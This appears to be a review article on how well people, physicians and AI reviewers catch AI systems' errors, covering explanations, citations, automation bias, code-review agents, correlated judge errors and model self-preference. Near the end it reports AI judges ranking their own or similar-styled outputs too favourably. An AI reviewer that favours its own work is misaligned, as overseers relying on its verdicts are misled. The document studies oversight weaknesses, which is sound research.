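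The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25, which saw different material beside the answer. One version was the raw reasoning that the model generates before it answers. Another was an argument for the answer that a second model wrote afterwards. The acceptance rates they report give these catch rates and false alarm rates:

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers wrongly rejected |
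|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| Raw reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people without informing them. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The results for the raw reasoning fit less well, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People caught the largest share of errors when they saw arguments for and against, but they still missed almost half. They caught about seven more wrong answers in a hundred than people who saw no explanation, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

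Participants were poor judges of which material helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other version, although their catch rate was lowest when they saw it. They called the raw reasoning helpful in only 57% of cases.

A larger experiment found the same effect with everyday facts. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented assistant that was wrong half the time. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their own answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

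In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and on average they were at least as confident when they adopted its wrong answers as when they agreed with its right ones. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants adopted it in nine of them. Their confidence in those nine cases averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they had agreed with a right answer.

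### Style, hedging and warnings

Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in fewer words. On school word problems, all three styles lowered the balanced score for every model they tried, by as much as 0.08. On other questions, the effects were small and mixed. Changing the layout may still help people, since Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which readers caught more errors when the reasoning was in a more readable format.

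Experiments disagree more sharply about hedging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Readers who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

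Zhu and colleagues, whose AI raters had no such help from matched wording, hedged the answers in which a model had least confidence and varied the share they hedged from none to all. The best result usually came from hedging everything or nothing, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If low confidence had pointed to errors, hedging only the doubtful answers should have worked best. Hedged wording can only convey a model's confidence, which for these models was often a poor guide to their errors. The conflict may therefore come from the models, or from the difference between human readers and AI raters.

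Organisations that offer a chatbot often rely on a simpler measure, a notice that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments relevant to such chatbots and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were as likely to take its diagnostic advice as students who saw no warning. The review found few experiments on real organisations' chatbots, so most of its evidence comes from similar tasks.

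They also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which experiments often treat as one. Bo and colleagues (2025), whose experiment the review describes, tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words the model was unsure of, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some of the tests, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. More specific information was more effective. People recognized errors more successfully in three kinds of task when Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told them where the AI system tended to fail.

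### What readers could actually check

Zhu and colleagues got consistent improvements only when they added information missing from the original explanation. For mathematics, they generated several answers to the same question, used a model to find where the answers disagreed, and rewrote the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This method raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks. It did not help consistently on factual questions, perhaps because several answers can repeat the same false fact.

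For factual questions, they split each explanation into claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check every one. Raters saw a note beside any claim the model judged false or could not verify. Balanced scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. Because the stronger model did much of the checking before the rater read anything, the gain depends on how reliable that model is.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, clickable sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Sources increased agreement with right answers less than explanations did. Visible contradictions in an explanation also reduced agreement with wrong answers. In one contradiction from the think-aloud study, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted twice. The evidence on contradictions is weaker because only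 three of the twelve wrong explanations in the main experiment contained any. The researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways.

The think-aloud study shows how a source can help. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

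Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared sources with explanations. An AI system extracted facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of these facts with plausible false ones, and 162 people judged whether each fact was correct. For example, one true finding was that feeding predators had cut a bird's nest losses from 53% to 22%, and the false version was that predator sightings had dropped by 70%. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an AI explanation but none of the article.

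The accuracy and acceptance figures that Irons and colleagues report imply roughly these rates:

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers wrongly rejected | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 86% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 83% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 81% | 25 |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but readers with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others. This gap was largest for lists and summaries, where a reader has to compare several statements with the text. The three paragraphs saved time, but people who saw them rejected more correct answers, possibly because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm those answers.

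The experiment's design made the AI explanations more likely to mislead. The researchers asked a model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to mistake a one-sided argument for an independent verdict. Explanations that presented both sides might have misled them less. The result is still relevant to any product that shows a system's argument for its own answer under a label such as "verified".

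Other studies that seem to contradict the good results for sources gave readers different things to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which the intervention discredited AI as a source of information. It made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Unlike a link or a passage, a warning about AI gives the reader nothing to compare with the claim.

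Readers also don't always open the links they are given. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with an AI search tool in which participants rarely clicked on the sources. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened enough of the supporting material, so their catch rates cover only readers who had. Workplace surveys give a better idea of how many people check when no experimenter has asked them to.

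Opening a source does not always help. In the think-aloud study, some links were broken and others led to pages with no relevant information. The problem is harder when the system has retrieved the wrong evidence or too little of it. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VArify*, using a chatbot that answers food-science questions from a database of facts drawn from research papers. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the chatbot looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as a food to search for. Its table of evidence had no row for spinach and did not show that one was missing.

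Lee and colleagues tried to make such gaps easier to see by showing the evidence before the answer and letting users trace each fact to a sentence in a paper. The six people who tried the system had experience in food science, and some recognised from their own knowledge that the database was incomplete. The researchers concluded that users cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Most lay readers would have to notice the missing row without that background, whereas a physician reading a cited trial can draw on clinical training.

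## Experiments with physicians: what qualified reviewers catch and miss

Lay readers may not know enough to tell whether an AI system's sources prove its answer. Physicians know much more, at least in their own specialty, so they should be better at catching errors. In most of the experiments since 2024, physicians did better with an AI system than without one. But they also accepted many of its wrong answers and rejected some of its right ones.

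### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

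When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the outcome varied with how the physician had judged the passages:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

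Physicians who saw no support in the passages for a wrong answer nearly always kept their own answer. Those who thought they saw support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage can have proved those wrong answers, but a passage may cover the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The groups are also small, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%, while the one for the 92% starts at 79%. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't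 show that the citations caused the changes. Some of the overall gain may have come from physicians taking a second look at the question.

The physicians also had little independent evidence. CORA had selected the passages, and the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook and asked participants not to consult colleagues or other references. A dermatologist in a clinic could look the question up elsewhere or examine the patient again, but whether they would may depend on the effort involved. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to confirm independently.

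### Physicians trained to expect errors

Chanda and colleagues did not tell participants that some of CORA's answers were wrong. Physicians taught about the weaknesses of language models might have been more careful. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically, in physicians with this kind of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

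The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. They shuffled the cases to hide any pattern. Three other physicians, who did not know who was in which group, then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

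Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and in 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

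The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a chatbot that is wrong in half of the cases is worse than no chatbot.

Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience therefore mattered mainly when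 the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

Explanations may not solve the problem for clinicians any more than for lay readers. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

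A warning about a particular case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for every case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects, although only the traffic light could help physicians identify which recommendations to doubt.

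### Harm over all cases and over wrong outputs

In experiments with planted errors, the AI system is wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. With a more accurate system, harm can look negligible even if reviewers rarely notice its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The researchers built an AI system that classifies images of lung tissue and tested it with eight pathologists. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the system's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. Across the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy was 83.2% without the system and 91.7% with it.

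Guo and colleagues counted 12 harmful adoptions, in which a pathologist was right without the system but adopted its wrong prediction when it was shown. That is 12 of 5,264 diagnoses, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of them, and in the other 5,144 there was no wrong prediction to adopt. The same trial therefore gives very different rates:

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
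| Harmful adoptions among all AI-assisted diagnoses | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Harmful adoptions among wrong predictions | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Final diagnoses that matched a wrong prediction | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| Correct final diagnoses despite a wrong prediction | 26 of 120 | 22% |

The 10% also understates how persuasive the wrong predictions were. In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without the system and so had no right diagnosis to abandon. That leaves at most 39 cases in which a pathologist who was right alone saw a wrong prediction. Pathologists adopted the wrong prediction in 12 of these, or at least 31%. In the dermatology experiment, physicians in the same position gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%.

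The first two rates in the table are related by a simple formula:

**harm rate over all cases = share of outputs that are wrong × harm rate over wrong outputs**

Here, 2.3% × 10% gives 0.23%, or about 2 harmful adoptions per 1,000 diagnoses. If the system were wrong 20% of the time and the same pathologists reacted to its errors in the same way, the rate would be 2%, or 20 per 1,000. Pathologists might become more suspicious of such a system, but the example shows that the low overall rate comes mostly from the system's accuracy.

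A hospital needs the rate over all cases to estimate how many patients the system will harm, and the rate over wrong outputs to judge whether a pathologist is an effective safeguard against the system's errors. The 81 cases in which both the pathologist and the system were wrong matter only for the second purpose. The system did not cause the pathologists' errors in those cases, but review did not stop the system's errors either, because the pathologists made the same ones.

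Pathologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnosis, so the system did not cause every change between the two readings. In 32 pairs of readings, the diagnosis was right without the system and wrong with it, but only 12 of these pairs met the definition of harmful adoption. Some of those 12, and some of the 477 diagnoses that improved, may also have changed for reasons other than the system's influence.

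### Finding what is missing

In all of these experiments, the system gave an answer that the physician could compare with another answer, but when a system omits something, the reviewer has nothing to compare. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM to measure omissions as well as wrong advice. They first posted it in December 2025 and have since revised it.

The researchers built 100 cases in ten specialties from written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering the details to protect patients. Eight language models proposed 17,278 possible actions, good and bad, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error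 is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

Experts judged that following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on which system in the main comparison gave it, and that doing nothing could have done so in 37%. These figures are estimates of possible harm in selected cases, not counts of injured patients.

The finding that omissions make up more than 80% of severe errors depends partly on how strictly the researchers scored answers. They used a language model to match each answer to the list of actions, and it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Even so, the model's matches agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' agreed with one another's, so faulty matching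 is unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

One NOHARM case shows why omissions are hard to see. A woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue treatment. Wu and colleagues print shortened answers from two models. One answer is to give the next infusion more slowly, with three drugs beforehand and vital sign checks every 15 minutes. The other is to hold the next dose, contact her oncologist, and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist.

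A reviewer could check the first plan line by line and recognize each precaution as a familiar way to make an infusion safer. Nothing in the plan would remind them of the missing referral. To notice it, they would have to write their own list of what a patient needs after a severe reaction and compare it with the plan.

A checklist from the same system may omit the referral too, so a clinical guideline or a colleague's plan is a better starting point. If the reviewer writes the list before reading the system's answer, the answer can't influence what goes on it, but this uses up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

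### Good advice that physicians leave out

Wu and colleagues also tested whether physicians and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses. They asked 101 US generalist physicians to each write plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases the physicians could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

The score combines precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that experts rated appropriate, and recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan contains:

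**score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

In both shares, a severe item counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate item eight times as much. Suppose a case requires one action whose omission would be severe, two whose omission would be moderate and five whose omission would be mild. Their weights total 24 + 16 + 5 = 45. A plan that omits only the first action covers seven of the eight items, but its recall is 21 ÷ 45, or 47%. Even if everything in the plan is appropriate, it scores 0.64 out of 1.

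Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. Physicians who used it exchanged messages with it only 1.8 times per case on average. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the physicians must have included useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed.

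The physicians may have rejected some suggestions for good reasons, or intended to carry them out without writing them down. The scoring gives no credit for unwritten intentions, which may disadvantage people who write brief notes. But the same rules applied to the plans they wrote without AI, so strict scoring doesn't explain why access to AI helped.

### When expert review improves on the system

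Earlier trials also found that physicians did not make full use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In two later trials that Bokov and colleagues summarise, AI improved physicians' results, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

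Advocates of expert review can point to the errors that physicians stopped, and critics can point to the right answers they discarded. The dermatology and pathology experiments make it possible to count both. The last three rows below follow from counts and percentages that Chanda and colleagues and Guo and colleagues report:

| | Dermatology | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% right | 83.2% right |
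| Physicians with AI | 82.6% right | 91.7% right |
| AI alone | 87.5% right | 97.7% right |
| AI wrong, physician's final answer right | 31 of 92 (34%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |
| AI right, physician's final answer wrong | 67 of 644 (10%) | about 340 of 5,144 (7%) |

In both experiments, accepting every AI answer would have produced more right answers than letting physicians decide. Physicians corrected a fairly large share of the AI's wrong answers and replaced a small share of its right answers with wrong ones. But the AI gave many more right answers than wrong ones, so the physicians introduced more errors than they fixed.

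Let e be the share of AI answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that physicians put right, and d the share of right answers that end up wrong after review. Review then produces more right answers than accepting everything only if

**e × c > (1 − e) × d**

Given the rates in the table, this requires an AI error rate above about 24% in both experiments. The AI's actual error rates were 12.5% in dermatology and 2.3% in pathology.

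This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. In dermatology, the physicians introduced about two errors for each one they stopped, so review would have been worthwhile if the errors they stopped were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as those they introduced. In pathology they introduced about 13 for each one they stopped, so the errors they stopped would have had to be more than about 13 times as harmful. Neither experiment compared the harm from the two kinds of error.

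The test conditions also favoured the AI systems. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had rated its search results as sufficient. Guo and colleagues ran their trial at a single hospital, which had also supplied slides for training the system, so it might make more mistakes elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice. In a clinic, the physician can also ask the patient a question or order another test, and so get evidence the system never had.

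Neither reading requires the physician or the system to make the final decision in every case. A clinic could send disagreements to a second specialist. In the dermatology experiment, that would have meant a second opinion on at least 219 of the 736 decisions (30%), including every one in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first. Both were wrong at first in another 44 decisions, and any in which they chose the same wrong answer would not have gone to the second specialist.

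## Tests of AI reviewers: what they find and which errors they share

A second AI system can review an output in minutes for a few dollars, without taking up a specialist's time. Its value as a safeguard depends on how many errors it catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it catches errors that other reviewers miss. Most of the detailed evidence comes from software projects, because they keep a record of every change and the bugs people later found in it.

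### Reviewing changes with known bugs

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program by submitting the lines they want to add or remove. A colleague reviews the lines and, if satisfied, merges the change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used records of this process to build CRBugBench, a test for review agents, which are AI systems that can open files, search the code and run programs before they write a review.

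The public part of the test has 1,000 code changes, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the programmer fixed it. In the other half, the bug was merged and someone reported it later. The researchers traced each later fix back to the change that had introduced the bug.

The agent sees the code as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, and nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models then vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. In a sample of 40 reviews, their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' verdicts. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

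The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had the known bug among its top five findings in 79.6% of the changes where humans had caught it before merging and in 64.2% of those where it was found only afterwards. The average of the two rates is 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. On average, a review cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes.

Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private code bases at one company. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. To recognise the others, a reviewer had to run the program or know how the rest of it worked.

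Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of the reviews that Yang and colleagues analysed, but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the programmer's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Running the code would have provided independent evidence, but agents spent only about 8% of their steps doing so.

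### The human figure and the missing false alarm rate

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The 50% is not a measured catch rate. It follows from the decision to take half of the changes from cases where humans had caught the bug and half from cases where they had missed it. The 82.1% depends on the same decision, since it is the 50% that humans caught plus 64.2% of the other half. With a different mix, the same agent would produce different totals:

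| Share of bugs humans caught before merging | Best agent alone | Humans and agent together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 50% (as in the test) | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |

In the last row, humans would beat the agent by 80% to 76.5%. The researchers say they found similar numbers of both kinds of bug while building the test, but no such count can include bugs that nobody has noticed. Regardless of the mix of the two kinds, the agent found almost two thirds of the known bugs that had got past human reviewers, and its top five findings omitted about a fifth of the bugs that humans had caught. The agent and the human reviewers would therefore each have added something to the other's review.

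The test provides no false alarm rate, because every change in it contains a bug. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the judges only looked for the one that matched the known bug. The rest may be real problems, trivial complaints or mistakes. Yang and colleagues mention a study by Cihan and colleagues (2025) of 4,335 changes in industry. In that study, developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and changes took longer to complete on average.

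### Finding a vulnerability and explaining it

A security vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used programs, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. For most of them, the researchers confirmed the flaw by checking that the same attack failed on the code before the change, worked after it, and failed again after the later repair.

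Their test, SecPRBench, has a stricter standard than a warning in the right place. An agent gets credit only if it explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe, and which security condition fails. Each agent reviewed every change once, and also reviewed a version that included the repair:

| Model | Flaws found | Share of 265 | Fixed versions with at least one finding | Estimated cost per review |
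|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 92.5% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 82.6% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 97.4% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 85.3% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 92.8% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 59.6% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 63.4% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 75.8% | $3.33 |
| At least one of the eight | 242 | 91.3% | | |

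The differences between the top four are small enough to be due to chance. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file involved in the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left the program using memory after releasing it. All eight agents commented on the file involved, but four said that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT agents reported a logic error. A developer who acted on either report might have repaired the wrong thing. In another 22% of the misses, the agent reported nothing.

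Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reports in this test and was also one of the models tested. This overlap seems to have had little effect on the verdicts. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached the same verdict on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings, and changing the judge altered only seven verdicts on Opus 5.5's own reports.

No agent received a positive verdict on any fixed version of the code, but this doesn't show that the agents avoided false alarms. The judge could credit a finding only if the flaw was still in the code, so even an agent that wrongly reported the old flaw would have received a negative verdict, as Yang, Yang and colleagues point out. The agents still reported something on most fixed versions, and nobody checked how many of those reports were right.

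Agents that diagnosed the vulnerability correctly showed some sign of responding to its repair. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, it reported nothing on the fixed version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when the finding was wrong.

Software built for security review had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's catch rate by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's catch rate by 7.7 points on the changes it completed, and found six flaws that all eight ordinary agents had missed. But it cost about ten times as much and listed 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. A developer would have had to sort through at least 14 findings in each of its reports on those six flaws.

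### When reviewers miss the same cases

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 30% × 30%, or 9%, of errors get past both, and if they miss exactly the same cases, 30% do. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

**m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With m at 30% and r at 0.39, both reviewers miss about 17%.

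The eight agents in SecPRBench often missed the same flaws. All eight missed 23 of them, or 8.7%. If their misses had been independent, multiplying their miss rates gives about a 0.02% chance that all eight would miss a given flaw, or an expected total of 0.05 flaws. Three of the agents, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3, together found 238 flaws, and the other five added only four.

Two models from the same company overlapped even more in what they missed. GPT-6 sol missed 63 flaws, and the older GPT-5.6 sol found only four of them. At its average catch rate of 55.8%, GPT-5.6 sol would have found about 35 if the two models' misses had been independent.

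Two models can miss the same errors without having learned the same mistakes, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. Suppose two reviewers catch every error in the easier half, and each independently misses 60% of the harder half. Each then misses 30% of all errors, and both miss 18%, which is twice the 9% you get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Besides difficulty and similar training, Yang, Yang and colleagues list mistakes by the judge and overly demanding reference answers as possible causes of the 23 shared misses.

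The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers' families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. For a panel of k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

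**effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the annotators disagreed. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% when items were divided more finely by difficulty. The sentences were often ambiguous, though, so some of these errors are disagreements with popular opinion.

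*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar results for ten AI judges that compared pairs of AI answers. Together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family or the wording of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

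Comparing several models' answers won't reveal an error they all make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so a lawyer who saw all 15 answers would usually have had the right one, but wouldn't have known which it was.

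*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Such models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to detect those that remain.

In code review, combining reviews from different models worked no better than combining several from one model. Yang, He and colleagues had an agent merge three reviews into one list. When GPT-5.6 sol wrote all three, the share of bugs that appeared in the top five findings rose by 2.4 percentage points for bugs humans had caught and 4.6 points for bugs they had missed. When three different models wrote the reviews, the share rose by 1.2 and 3.8 points. Both approaches more than tripled the cost.

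### Do models favour their own output?

A model that reviews its own answer may be too lenient. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical answers by comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with the ranking a panel of other models gave it. This separates favouritism from quality, since a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. Models ranked their own answers higher than the panel did. Qwen did so even though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

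Hiding who wrote each answer did not remove the bias. Showing the names made it about 8% smaller. The models therefore seem to favor answers written in a style like their own, whether or not names are shown.

Style may explain much of models' preference for their own work. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own program to DeepSeek's in 75.2% of cases, while two other models that judged the same pairs preferred Claude's in about 64%. When only one program contained a written description of what it did, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such surface differences, Claude no longer favoured its own code.

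*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models prefer AI-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It describes the self-preference in earlier studies as real but small, and varying between models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that some self-preference remained even when judges applied a list of specific criteria, and that it was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

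Either explanation gives a hospital or software team reason for caution. If an AI reviewer favors well-documented code, it may also approve well-documented mistakes too readily, and using a different company's model won't help if that model has the same preference. However, these experiments measure which answer a model prefers, not whether it overlooks errors. Neither code benchmark tests whether agents overlook errors in their own code, because both use changes from existing projects.

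### Rules and a second model in radiology

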